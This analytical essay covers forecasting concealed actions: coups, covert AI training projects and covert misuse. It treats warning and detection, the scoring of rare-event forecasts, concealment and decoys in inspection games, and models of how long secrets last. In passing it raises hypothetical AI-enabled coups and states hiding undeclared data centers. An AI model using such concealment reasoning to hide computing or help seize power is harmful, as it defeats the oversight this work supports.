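# Forecasting concealed actions: coups, secret AI projects and covert misuse

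## What concealed actions are and what counts as warning of them

A concealed action is one that the people behind it take steps to keep others from learning about in time to respond. Military coups are the best-documented example. Other examples are secret weapons programs, hidden AI projects and covert misuse of technology by organized groups. Governments and researchers try to predict such events with statistical models, crowds of human forecasters, intelligence agencies and, more recently, AI systems.

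These forecasts can fall far short of what an official needs. On 8 May 2014, three political scientists at Duke University delivered a forecast of which countries were most likely to lose a leader to a coup, a revolt or an assassination between April and September. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) put Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand at the top. The Thai army seized power two weeks later. An official in Bangkok who had read the ranking would have known that Thailand's government was in more danger than almost any other that summer, but not whether the army would act that week or who would give the order.

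### Coups, covert AI projects and covert misuse

Coups have the most careful definitions because scholars have had to count them. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as any illegal and overt move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. The definition doesn't require deaths, and an attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for seven days. It excludes popular uprisings, foreign invasions and self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes unconstitutional powers.

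Powell and Thyne's definition is a little narrow for the study of concealment. A president who plans to suspend the constitution has as much reason to hide it as a colonel does, so self-coups belong with the other power grabs. AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters, also belong there, though they are still hypothetical. The definition also requires a coup to be "overt", which matters to forecasters because a coup enters Powell and Thyne's list only when its concealment ends.

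A covert AI project is AI training or computing capacity that its owners hide from a government, a treaty partner or the public. For example, a state might agree to limit its AI training and then run an undeclared data center. Unlike a coup, such a project does not happen on a particular day, and it could run for years. Secret nuclear weapons programs are the closest precedent.

Covert misuse means that an organized group, such as a terrorist network, a criminal enterprise or a state's hacking unit, secretly uses AI or weapons technology to cause harm. Some of these groups prepare in secret for an attack that will be obvious when it happens, while others, especially spies and fraudsters, hope their actions will never be noticed.

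### Risk estimates, specific warning and detection

A risk estimate is the probability that a kind of event will happen within a stated period, without specifying who will act, when or how. The Duke ranking was a set of risk estimates. Specific warning is advance notice of who will act, what they will do and when, with a time window narrow enough to act on. Detection means finding a hidden activity that has already begun, and the detection lag is the time from when the activity starts until outsiders discover it.

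A single discovery can be both detection of one action and warning of another. Police who find officers plotting a coup have detected a conspiracy, perhaps months after it began. If they also learn the date, they have specific warning of the coup. Inspectors who find an undeclared weapons plant have detected a program and may also have early warning of a bomb. Evaluating a claim that somebody "saw it coming" therefore requires knowing which event they foresaw.

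Intelligence officers use an older pair of terms, "tactical warning" and "strategic warning". In *Strategic Warning*, an essay for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, Davis (2003) uses the first for the search for a particular incident's perpetrator, target, timing and method. The second concerns changes in the general level or character of a danger, identified well before any sign of a particular incident, so that officials can decide what to prepare for. He compares the official to a homeowner who can buy better locks without knowing which night a burglar will come.

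By that standard, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a tactical surprise. On Davis's reading of the public record, intelligence agencies had given strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, and officials believed the warning but did not take protective measures to match. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher writing in Good Authority, draws a similar distinction for North Korea. American agencies failed to warn of specific nuclear and missile tests, but decades earlier they had warned that the country would become able to target the US mainland, and their estimate of when was about right.

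Other writers define strategic and tactical warning differently. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, reviewed the American literature and found contradictory definitions. Many authors use tactical warning to include the minutes after an attack has begun, when missiles are in flight but have not landed, although this is detection. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote a standard handbook on the subject, reserved strategic warning for the judgment that an enemy has decided, or probably decided, to use force, which is already close to specific warning. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a military scheme with an "operational" stage in the middle and tactical warning only in the last days before a war. Proctor would stop using the terms strategic and tactical warning altogether. Davis's definitions fit the plainer vocabulary best, as the invented examples below show.

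| | Example: coup | Example: covert AI project | Nearest intelligence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | "This country has a 5 percent chance of a coup attempt this year." | "There is a 10 percent chance that some treaty member hides a large data center within five years." | Strategic warning |
| Specific warning | "The armored brigade will move on the palace this weekend." | "The ministry will begin an undeclared training run next month." | Tactical warning |
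| Detection | "Officers have been meeting to plan a takeover." | "This warehouse holds undeclared AI chips." | None of its own; often filed under tactical warning |

The fit is imperfect in one respect, because Davis wants strategic warning to report a change in the danger and persuade officials to prepare for it. If a probability stays the same from year to year and nobody urges officials to act on it, it is a risk estimate but hardly a warning.

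Even without secrecy, specific warning is limited because analysts cannot easily anticipate a decision that the people involved have not yet made. Proctor cites a 1992 task force of the Director of Central Intelligence, which pointed out that foreign leaders often have no fixed intentions in the early stages of a crisis.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Four measures do most of the work in judging forecasters.

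- Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of 100 cases that a forecaster puts at 10 percent, about 10 should happen.
- The Brier score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome, and lower is better: a 10 percent forecast costs (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the coup happens and 0.01 if it does not.
- Recall is the share of real events that the forecaster flagged: 6 flagged out of 10 coups is 60 percent.
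- Precision is the share of flagged cases that turned out to be real: if she flagged 30 countries to catch those 6 coups, it is 20 percent.

The list leaves out accuracy, the share of all forecasts that came true, because forecasts of rare events can score well on it without giving any warning. Predictive Heuristics, a site that publishes coup forecasts by Andreas Beger and Michael Ward, tested its models on the years 2010 to 2019. Coup attempts occurred in 18 country-years (one country observed for one year), or 1.2 percent of the total. A forecaster who answered "no coup" every time would have been right about 99 percent of the time but missed every attempt.

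Accuracy can be a misleading measure of skill at forecasting rare events. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) describes the case of Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, who made 2,803 tornado predictions in three months of 1884 and got more than 96 percent right. Critics soon pointed out that someone who knew nothing about tornadoes could have scored 98.2 percent by always predicting none. Yet Finley did have some skill, since his 100 alarms caught 28 of 51 tornadoes (recall 55 percent, precision 28 percent), while 100 random alarms would have caught about two.

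The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a fairer score that same year. It is the share of events that the forecaster caught minus the share of non-events that he wrongly flagged. Finley scores 0.52, and a forecaster who always says "no" scores zero. Ebert and Milne argue that, of the skill scores in the literature, only Peirce's is adequate for rare and severe events.

Peirce's score may overrate a model for someone who has to act on each alarm. In the data of Beger and colleagues, 44 of 25,748 country-months had an irregular change of leader. At a low cut-off, their model caught 22 of the 44 and raised 2,199 false alarms. Its Peirce's score was a respectable 0.41, but its precision was 1 percent. Those counts give an accuracy of 91 percent (the paper's text says 98.8 percent, which does not match them), while always predicting "no" would have been 99.8 percent accurate.

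Calibration and the Brier score can also mislead. A forecaster who gives every country the same 1.2 percent chance every year is well calibrated if the average holds, but his forecasts are useless to the official in Bangkok because they don't distinguish one country or year from another. His Brier score would be 0.0119, against 0.0120 for someone who always says zero. When events are this rare, scores near zero are easy to get, so a score means little unless it is compared with that of a simple rival forecast.

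The trouble grows as the time window shrinks. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), a machine-learning paper, sets out the relation between precision and the base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind happens in a given group and period. Write $p$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the share of quiet cases that the forecaster wrongly flags:

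$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \, r}{p \, r + (1-p)\, f}$$

Suppose a forecaster has a recall of 80 percent and wrongly flags 10 percent of cases where nothing happens. With a base rate of 1.2 percent a year, about 9 percent of her yearly alarms are real. If she forecasts single weeks instead, the base rate falls to roughly 0.02 percent, and with the same error rates only about one alarm in 540 is real. For half of her weekly alarms to be real, she could raise only about one false alarm per country per century. A well-placed informant might make that possible, but a ranking built on slow-moving facts such as national income probably would not.

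By the same arithmetic, a forecaster's precision depends on how close to an event a warning must fall to count as a hit. At a stricter cut-off, the model of Beger and colleagues flagged 81 country-months between 2001 and 2014, a period that includes the data they used to fit it. A leader fell in only 4 of those months, a precision of 4.9 percent. Another 38 were within six months of such a fall, and counting them as hits raises precision to 52 percent. The alarms identified unstable periods fairly well but were poor at identifying the month in which a leader fell.

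Writers disagree about how many false alarms an official should tolerate. One whom Proctor cites holds that people forgive a false alarm much more easily than a missed attack, while others answer that repeated false alarms dull everyone's reactions. The tolerable number presumably depends on how the official would respond to a warning. Posting extra guards for a week does little harm, but arresting a general on a bad tip could set off the crisis that the warning was meant to prevent.

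### What never enters the record

All of these scores require knowing what happened, but knowledge of concealed actions is incomplete, even for coups. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015*, are confident that their list of successful coups is complete, but they describe their coverage of failed attempts as good and of plots as more questionable.

Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumors. Large news organizations often miss them, and governments have a motive to invent or exaggerate them as an excuse for repression. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it is still unclear whether they would have attempted a coup. From 2,141 candidate events up to 2006, plus a few later ones, Powell and Thyne kept 457 coup attempts for 1950 to 2010, almost exactly half of them successful.

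The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, does count plots. Its list for 1945 to early 2026 has 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. If plotters often lose their nerve, abandoned conspiracies should far outnumber coups, so the low number of recorded conspiracies suggests that most abandoned ones never became public. The Cline Center is also still adding past events to its list, including 94 in January 2025. Of those, 66 came from re-examining cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

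These gaps distort scores in more than one direction. If an analyst warns of a real plot and the plotters quietly give up, perhaps because the government doubled the palace guard, her warning is recorded as a false alarm and her measured precision is too low. Measured recall tends to be too high, because a secret project that nobody has found does not count as a miss. Average detection lags also come out too short, because they leave out every project that is still hidden.

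Bollfrass observes that scholars and journalists judge intelligence agencies by a few spectacular failures, such as Pearl Harbor, because inquiries and news investigations expose failures, not routine competence. The gaps in the record are probably wider for covert AI projects and covert misuse than for coups, since there may never be a visible event, such as a tank outside the presidential palace, to settle whether anything happened.

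The question is whether any forecaster can name the actor, the act and a usable time window before a concealed action takes place, often enough and with few enough false alarms for the warnings to be worth acting on. The alternative is that forecasters can only estimate how likely such actions are in general. The evidence comes from the theory of forecasting under secrecy, statistical models of coups, forecasting contests with people and with AI, and the scored estimates and case histories of hidden weapons programs. Newer, more limited evidence comes from searches for hidden AI computing, incident reports on covert misuse and scenario studies of AI-aided power grabs.

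## Theory: what secrecy does to a forecast

Coups are so rare that most alarms about them would be false even without secrecy. Secrecy makes forecasting harder still, because the people behind a concealed action try to hide the evidence. A short calculation shows how much rarity and secrecy each weaken a forecast, and most of the older arguments about why warning fails concern one of the numbers in it.

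### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

An indicator is an observable sign that is more common when the event is coming. Its likelihood ratio is the hit rate (recall) divided by the false-alarm rate, which is how often the sign appears when the event is not coming.

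Suppose a fairly stable country has a 1 in 500 chance of a coup attempt in any given year, well below the world average. Suppose also that unexplained troop movements occur near the capital in 90 percent of the years with a coup attempt and in 5 percent of the years without one, a likelihood ratio of 18. In 10,000 such years, there would be 20 with a coup attempt, 18 of them with troop movements beforehand, and 9,980 without one, 499 of them with the same movements. An analyst who sees the movements should therefore put the probability of a coup attempt at 18 in 517, or only about 3.5 percent.

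To reach 50 percent, the analyst would need a likelihood ratio of 499. With the same hit rate, that means about one false alarm in 550 quiet years.

If the plotters disguise their troop movements well enough to cut the hit rate to 30 percent, the ratio falls to 6, and an alarm raises the probability of a coup to just 1.2 percent. The loss is worse when there is no alarm. When the movements were hard to hide, a year without an alarm cut the risk from 0.2 percent to 0.02 percent. Once the plotters can hide them, it cuts the risk only to 0.15 percent, so officials learn almost nothing from the absence of an alarm.

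| Starting risk 0.2 percent | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Risk after an alarm | Risk after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hides anything | 90% | 5% | 18 | 3.5% | 0.02% |
| Plotters conceal the sign | 30% | 5% | 6 | 1.2% | 0.15% |
| Noise or decoys triple the false alarms | 90% | 15% | 6 | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| Both | 30% | 15% | 2 | 0.4% | 0.16% |

The case for optimism is that the likelihood ratios of independent indicators multiply. Three indicators with a ratio of 18 each have a combined ratio of 5,832, which raises a probability of 1 in 500 to 92 percent. Even three concealed indicators with a ratio of 6 each would raise it to 30 percent.

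A strong warning requires all three indicators to appear. If each had a hit rate of 90 percent, all three would precede 73 percent of coup attempts, but at 30 percent they would precede fewer than 3 percent. Under good concealment, a strong warning is still possible, but most coups would arrive without one. The indicators also have to be independent, because two reports that trace back to the same colonel are little better evidence than one. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, an article that revisits Pearl Harbor, describes an analyst who updates on signals that may be correlated and must decide whether to alert her principal now or wait until she knows more. Waiting may bring another indicator, but it leaves less time to respond.

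Another weakness is that the 90 and the 5 percent are invented, and real analysts often have to guess such rates too. Doctors can estimate them for a diagnostic test by trying it on patients whose condition they later learn. A chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) recommends judging intelligence forecasts with methods borrowed from medicine, but notes that forecasters are notoriously reluctant to keep scorecards, or at least to publish them.

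### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, wrote the classic study of a warning failure, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). As quoted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection of her and her husband's work, she found that before the Japanese attack of December 1941, the United States had enough evidence pointing to it (signals) but far more irrelevant material (noise). The analysts who might have sorted this material worked in separate military services. Signals that look unmistakable today were ambiguous at the time, and a few were hard to reconcile with an attack on Hawaii. There was also good evidence for each of the wrong interpretations.

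In the odds calculation, noise raises the false-alarm rate. Tripling that rate weakens the evidence from an alarm exactly as much as cutting the hit rate to a third, but it barely weakens the evidence from silence, as the third row of the table shows. Noise and concealment are therefore different problems. An agency with too much noise can improve by sorting the information it already has, while an agency facing good concealment needs new sources.

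Wohlstetter's history also explains why failures look so avoidable afterwards. An inquiry gathers the signs that preceded an attack, which helps show the hit rate, but it seldom searches the quiet months as carefully to see how often similar signs led to nothing. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes the paradox that accurate signals are always in the pipeline before a major failure, and yet major failures are inevitable. In the worked example, likewise, troop movements precede 18 of the 20 coup attempts, yet any single alarm is still more than 96 percent likely to be false. But accurate signals may not always be available, since a small group that needs little equipment may leave none that anyone collects.

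The starting probability matters as much as the signals. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", a routine obsession with a few familiar dangers. Analysts who give an attack on Hawaii a one-in-a-million chance will still put it at only 1 in 2,000 after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 500. A good risk estimate therefore directly improves specific warnings. If a statistical model puts a country's yearly risk at 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 500, the same troop movements raise the probability to 27 percent instead of 3.5 percent.

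A vague expectation can still be useful. According to a CIA text on strategic warning, merely recognizing that Japan intended to attack Pearl Harbor or other American territory could have saved much of the fleet.

Wohlstetter later worried about what she called "slow Pearl Harbors", which the Washington Examiner's *A Slow Pearl Harbor* contrasts with the sudden shocks of 1941 and 2001. A covert AI project would be one of the slow kind, giving analysts more than one chance to notice it. If an indicator has a 30 percent chance of appearing each year that the project exists, it has an 83 percent chance of appearing at least once in five years, against a 23 percent chance of a false alarm over the same period if there is no project. Five years without the indicator would cut the odds that the project exists almost fivefold. These figures hold only if the chance of seeing the indicator each year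 is independent of the years before. If the owners have hidden the project where the agency's sensors cannot reach, looking for five years is no more informative than looking for one.

### Betts on why failures are inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, and less from analysts who overlook relevant data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Evidence is ambiguous, busy people judge it by what they already believe, and the reforms that follow a disaster decay as the memory fades.

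Betts did not think that reorganization would cure this, because most remedies make something else worse. In worst-case analysis, analysts who report every sign that could mean an attack will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will learn to ignore the warnings. Leaders will also learn to ignore a devil's advocate if he argues against the prevailing view every week. In a later book, reviewed in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007), Betts still held that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures and that reformers should be content with small changes.

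Forecasters are strongly tempted to predict every time that nothing will happen. Betts repeats a story about an official who served in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year the worriers came to him with predictions of war, and every year he denied them. He was wrong only twice, about the two world wars. A forecaster who always says "no coup" would likewise be right most of the time but miss every coup.

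Betts's claim that intelligence failures are inevitable means that some will happen whatever anyone does, which is compatible with analysts foreseeing most attacks. And if leaders dismiss correct warnings, then somebody was able to give them. His argument is fairly hopeful about analysts and gloomy about the people they work for. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* also holds that analysis is rarely the bottleneck, and that an official who acts on a warning that doesn't come true suffers visible consequences. The Cipher Brief is a trade publication for the intelligence and security world, so its readers have some interest in that conclusion. A warning that came true also did not necessarily deserve belief when it arrived. If it was one of thirty similar warnings, the leader who dismissed it may have been reasoning well.

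### Secrets, mysteries and hidden preferences

So far the analyst has been looking for a fact that somebody else knows, but often no such fact exists yet. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who chaired the US National Intelligence Council in the 1990s, popularized a distinction between secrets and mysteries. A secret is something that a spy could steal or a sensor could detect, such as the location of a data center or the date that plotters have set for a coup. A mystery has no answer yet, because it depends on choices that people have not made.

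Most concealed actions involve both secrets and mysteries. The existence of a conspiracy is a secret, but whether the commander of the palace guard will join it on the night may be a mystery even to him. If the plotters themselves would put the chance of going ahead at 40 percent, an agency that had recruited every one of them could not make a better forecast than 40 percent. A covert AI project that is already running consists mostly of secrets, which is a reason to expect detection to be easier than specific warning. Its owners' plans for using the system could still be a mystery.

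The economist Timur Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many participants. In his account, set out in articles from 1989 and 1991, people living under a repressive government hide what they think of it. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must protest openly before they will join in. They may not know anyone else's threshold, and they have good reason to conceal their own.

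An example with ten people illustrates Kuran's point. Suppose their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person protests alone, because the second is waiting for two others, and the protest stops there. If the second person becomes slightly angrier and needs only one other, he joins the first, the two of them bring in the third, and so on until nine people are in the street. In a survey that measured every threshold exactly, the average would have moved only from 4.7 to 4.6. An observer would have seen almost no change before the revolution, but historians will find it easy to explain, because the anger of the nine is plain to everyone afterwards.

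In a coup, every officer must guess what the others will do. Participants in a popular uprising face the same problem, although no group of plotters conceals an uprising. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) build a statistical model of coups around this problem. In their model, a government has a strength $\theta$, and a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least $\theta$. If $\theta$ is below 0, the government falls whatever happens. If it is above 1, the government is safe, and in between the outcome depends on how many join. Each person receives a private, slightly inaccurate impression of $\theta$ and joins if the government looks weak enough. These decisions determine a critical strength $\theta^*$, below which governments fall.

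An outside forecaster doesn't receive any of these impressions. She may know from public facts that governments of this type have an average strength $z$ with a spread of $\tau$. Her best estimate of the chance that a coup would succeed is then

$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^* - z}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If joining a successful coup is worth as much as joining a failed one costs, and everyone's impression is nearly exact, $\theta^*$ works out at 0.5. With an average strength of 0.8 and a spread of 0.3, the forecaster arrives at 16 percent. The officers, meanwhile, know almost exactly how strong this government is this year. The model gives her a respectable risk estimate and explains why she cannot improve on it without their information.

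The theory should not be relied on too heavily. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that found only limited support for its predictions about how people coordinate. Their model also treats each country-year separately, so it is of little use for forecasting the week or month of a coup. And officers reveal some of their hidden preferences when they talk to their wives and to one another, so an agency that hears some of this has moved part of the way from $z$ towards $\theta$.

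### Plotters who watch the same indicators

Plotters can study how their opponents try to detect them and adapt. Hansen (2011) draws on three decades in the US government, much of it spent on nuclear weapons estimates. In *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, he writes that small secret programs lack the large sites that made Soviet forces visible, and that governments became better at hiding things as knowledge of satellites spread. An indicator is therefore likely to detect a smaller share of future cases than of past ones, especially if the analyst has published it.

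Decoys raise a warning sign's false-alarm rate. If plotters can stage troop movements in years when they plan no coup, such movements may become as common in quiet years as before a coup. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing them should not change the forecast, even though they still precede coups as often as before. The CIA text concludes more generally that strategic warning must deal above all with deception, because it deals mainly with intentions.

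Game theorists model this contest as an inspection game. In a simple version with invented numbers, an inspector decides each year whether to search a site. Searching lowers her payoff by 1, and missing a violation lowers it by 50. If there is a violation, a search finds it 90 percent of the time and prevents the harm. The violator gains 1 if he gets away with it and loses 4 if she catches him.

Neither can settle on a fixed plan. If she always searched, he would never cheat and her searches would be wasted, but if she never searched, he would always cheat. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between their two options. He is indifferent when his chance of getting caught is 20 percent, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1, so she must search in 22 percent of years (0.2/0.9). She is indifferent when the expected harm a search prevents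 equals the cost of the search. If $c$ is the rate of cheating, then $c$ × 0.9 × 50 = 1, so he cheats in 2.2 percent of years.

The inspector in this game knows everything about her opponent except his next move. She can work out the 2.2 percent, but her best possible forecast is a risk estimate. She cannot predict the year in which he will act, because he avoids any pattern in his timing that she could exploit.

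Suppose concealment reduces the success rate of a search from 90 percent to 30 percent. She then has to search in 67 percent of years, and he cheats in 6.7 percent of years, three times as often as before. She still catches 20 percent of violations, because that share depends only on what he stands to gain and lose. Better sensors would therefore reduce violations without improving recall. A government that judged its warning service by recall alone could cancel a program that was preventing two-thirds of violations.

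If the inspector can publicly commit to searching at random slightly more than 22 percent of the time, the other side no longer gains by cheating. Her average yearly loss, counting both searches and harm, falls from about 1.1 units to 0.22, and she does not need to forecast anything. This works better for sites that a treaty allows her to search than for barracks in a foreign capital.

Real plotters are also worse at this than the violator in the game, because they have deadlines and rivals and make mistakes. Hansen notes that chance sightings gave the first sign of India's preparations for a nuclear test in 1995 and of some facilities in North Korea and Syria. Analysts can also treat an attempt at concealment as evidence, but this may be weak evidence because governments hide so much. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had a long record of hiding weapons programs, and American intelligence misjudged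 what was there before the 2003 invasion.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

If the president acts on a correct warning of a plot and the plotters give up, the warning is recorded as a false alarm. In a note to *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim on the same problem in war. If an attacker cancels his plans because he has lost surprise, the analysts' success makes their prediction false and discredits them.

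Weather forecasters don't face this. As Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out, carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, while governments react to one another's moves. A little algebra shows how badly the reaction can distort a score. If a share $v$ of an analyst's warnings concern real plots that would otherwise go ahead, and the government's response stops a share $s$ of those, her measured precision is

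$$v\,(1 - s)$$

With $v$ at 50 percent and $s$ at 80 percent, her recorded precision is 10 percent. A much worse analyst, whose warnings are right 10 percent of the time and who everyone ignores, would get the same score.

The lost credibility can do harm later. The Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. Betts, citing the military historian Michael Handel, reports that because the chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, he could not argue effectively against the intelligence officers or persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. When a predicted event doesn't happen, the warning may have been baseless or early, or it may have prevented the event, and the people deciding whether to trust the next warning usually can't tell which.

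Responses to a forecast can also make a poor forecast look good. If a coup warning prompts a government to plan a purge, officers who hear that it is coming may strike first, and an analyst who had little evidence of a plot will then appear to have foreseen one.

This problem has partial remedies. An analyst can state her forecast conditionally, as the probability of a coup if the president does nothing. Evaluators can search trial records or the archives of a fallen government for plots that were never carried out, although the government may have invented a plot that it prosecuted. They can also concentrate on forecasts that nobody in power acted on. Academic coup models and public forecasting contests probably come closest to providing such forecasts, so their scores should be less affected by the problem than those of a president's intelligence service. A warning that leads the president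 to prevent a coup is the most useful kind to him, but he may fire the analyst who gave it when no coup occurs.

### How long people keep a secret

The strongest reason to expect concealed actions to come to light is that they involve people, and people talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on this in order to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could not have stayed secret. Assume that each of $N$ people has the same small probability $p$ of exposing the secret in a year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. The probability that the secret is out after $t$ years is then approximately

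$$L = 1 - e^{-pNt}$$

Grimes estimated $p$ from three real cases. The lowest estimate came from PRISM, the internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes counted the agency's whole staff of 30,000, used a duration of six years, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least one half. Setting $L$ to 0.5 gives $p = \ln 2/(30{,}000 \times 6)$, or 3.9 in a million. Grimes's own formula, which has $1-(1-p)^N$ in place of $pN$, gives his published figure of 4.09 in a million.

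For 5,000 people over five years, $pNt$ is about 0.10 and the chance of exposure is just under 10 percent. For 50 people over the same period, the chance is 0.1 percent. Grimes's highest estimate of $p$, 2.45 in 10,000, comes from a scandal over false forensic testimony at the FBI that involved 500 people over six years. With that estimate, the chance is at least 97 percent for the large group and 6 percent for the small one. Because the results for the same 5,000 people range from 10 to 97 percent, the model supports only the loose conclusion that exposure becomes more likely with more people and more time, and that a few dozen people can probably keep a secret for years.

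Critics have argued both that the estimate of $p$ is too high and that it is too low. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three cases are conspiracies that came to light and nobody can count the ones that didn't, which would make $p$ too high. If PRISM was the only one of ten similar programs to leak within six years, $p$ falls by a factor of almost seven. Grimes concedes that the bias may exist but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it.

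The head counts bias the estimate of $p$ the other way. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that 30,000 includes everyone at the NSA, even janitors, when hundreds or even tens of people may have known about the program. If 300 knew, $p$ is a hundred times higher, and 50 people would face the same 10 percent risk over five years that Grimes's figure gives for 5,000. There is no good way to tell which error is larger. Hagen adds, following the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, that the people who exposed the three secrets were insiders at the institutions but not conspirators, so $p$ may not measure what Grimes intended.

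The original formula also had a mathematical error. When the number of conspirators changed over time, the calculated probability that a secret had come out could fall from one year to the next. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this, and the results for a constant number of people stand. A smaller flaw remains because Grimes uses the yearly probability of a leak as a rate. This caps the rate at one leak a year, so a group of any size needs at least three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weeks instead, and 2.1 million telecom workers reach 95 percent in 20 weeks. The flaw hardly matters for groups of a few thousand, and the simpler $pNt$ avoids it.

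Hagen's most important objection for a forecaster is that a secret needs to last only until the plan has succeeded. Leaks exposed PRISM only after six years, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, only about 25 years after penicillin had become an effective cure. If fifty officers needed to keep a coup plot secret for three months, the chance of a leak would be 0.3 percent even at Grimes's highest value of $p$. That figure is probably too low, because a recruit who changes his mind can sell the secret to the president instead of giving it to a newspaper. Machiavelli, whom Grimes quotes, thought it miraculous when many men kept a conspiracy secret for long.

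Grimes's model leaves out discovery by outsiders, which is the greatest risk to a large project's secrecy. If satellites, inspectors or customs officers have a chance $h$ of finding the project each year, the exponent becomes $(pN + h)t$. With an $h$ of 0.2, the 5,000-person project has a 67 percent chance of being discovered within five years, up from 10 percent. Outsiders can look for the buildings and equipment a nuclear program needs, or for the power use and heat of a large data center. If AI systems took over much of the work, $N$ would shrink and leaks would become rarer, but outsiders could still find the buildings. A plot among 50 officers may leave no comparable trace until the troops move.

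## Statistical models of coups

Statistical models of coups measure how closely a country's politics, wealth and recent history resemble those of countries where soldiers have tried to seize power before. Instead of searching for plots, they use data that plotters can do little to distort, such as infant mortality rates. But these data change slowly, and most are the same whether or not anyone is currently plotting.

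### How researchers build a model

Researchers start with a table that has one row per country per year or month. One column records whether there was a coup attempt, usually according to the list that Powell and Thyne maintain. The other columns hold facts that might help predict one. Researchers fit a model to the earlier rows, then test how well it ranks the later ones by coup risk.

*Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (Predictive Heuristics, 2017), by Andreas Beger, describes models that he and Michael Ward trained on data from 1960 to 2006 and tested on data from 2007 to 2016. The predictors included how long each leader had held power and how they had gained it, the type of government, national income, infant mortality, recent coups, food and oil prices, and the spread of cell phones and the internet. Beger and Ward used a lasso regression, which drops predictors that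 add little, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They ran each method once for successful coups and once for failed attempts, then combined the results. If a country has a 4 percent chance of a successful coup and a 6 percent chance of a failed one, its chance of an attempt of either kind is 1 − 0.96 × 0.94, or about 10 percent.

Much of the trouble comes from missing data. The table should have had about 9,500 rows but ended up with about 6,700, mostly because figures such as national income were missing. The missing rows include about 30 percent of the known coup attempts. Many of the missing rows cover newly independent former colonies in the 1960s and 1970s, where one would most expect a military coup. Similarly, Denmark's export credit agency, EIFO, lacks the data to score Afghanistan, Yemen, Somalia or South Sudan in its 2025 model of regime risk.

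Beger and Ward also left out some obvious predictors. Infighting within the army would be a useful predictor, but it is hard to measure. Election dates can give the model information from the future. For example, Ghana's 1966 coup led to an election in 1969, so including the number of years to the next election would have given the model a clue about the coup. The model would then have performed better in tests than it could in live use.

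The base rate of coups depends on the list and the period. Powell and Thyne count 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, or 7.5 a year. The Cline Center counts 880 realized and failed coups since 1945, or almost 11 a year, even though its period includes the 2010s, when attempts were less common. On Powell and Thyne's list, a little under 4 percent of country-years since 1960 had an attempt, compared with 1.2 percent in the 2010s. Researchers also disagree about some entries. Powell and Thyne count the fall of Ukraine's president in 2014 as a coup, while Beger thinks it was closer to a revolution.

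### Two scores for the same ranking

A coup model assigns each country a probability of a coup. Recall and precision depend on the cutoff an official chooses for flagging countries, so researchers prefer two measures that cover every possible cutoff.

The AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen row with a coup above a randomly chosen row without one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The AUC-PR (area under the precision-recall curve) is roughly the model's average precision across thresholds, from the strictest to one low enough to catch every coup. On this measure, a random ranking scores no better than the base rate.

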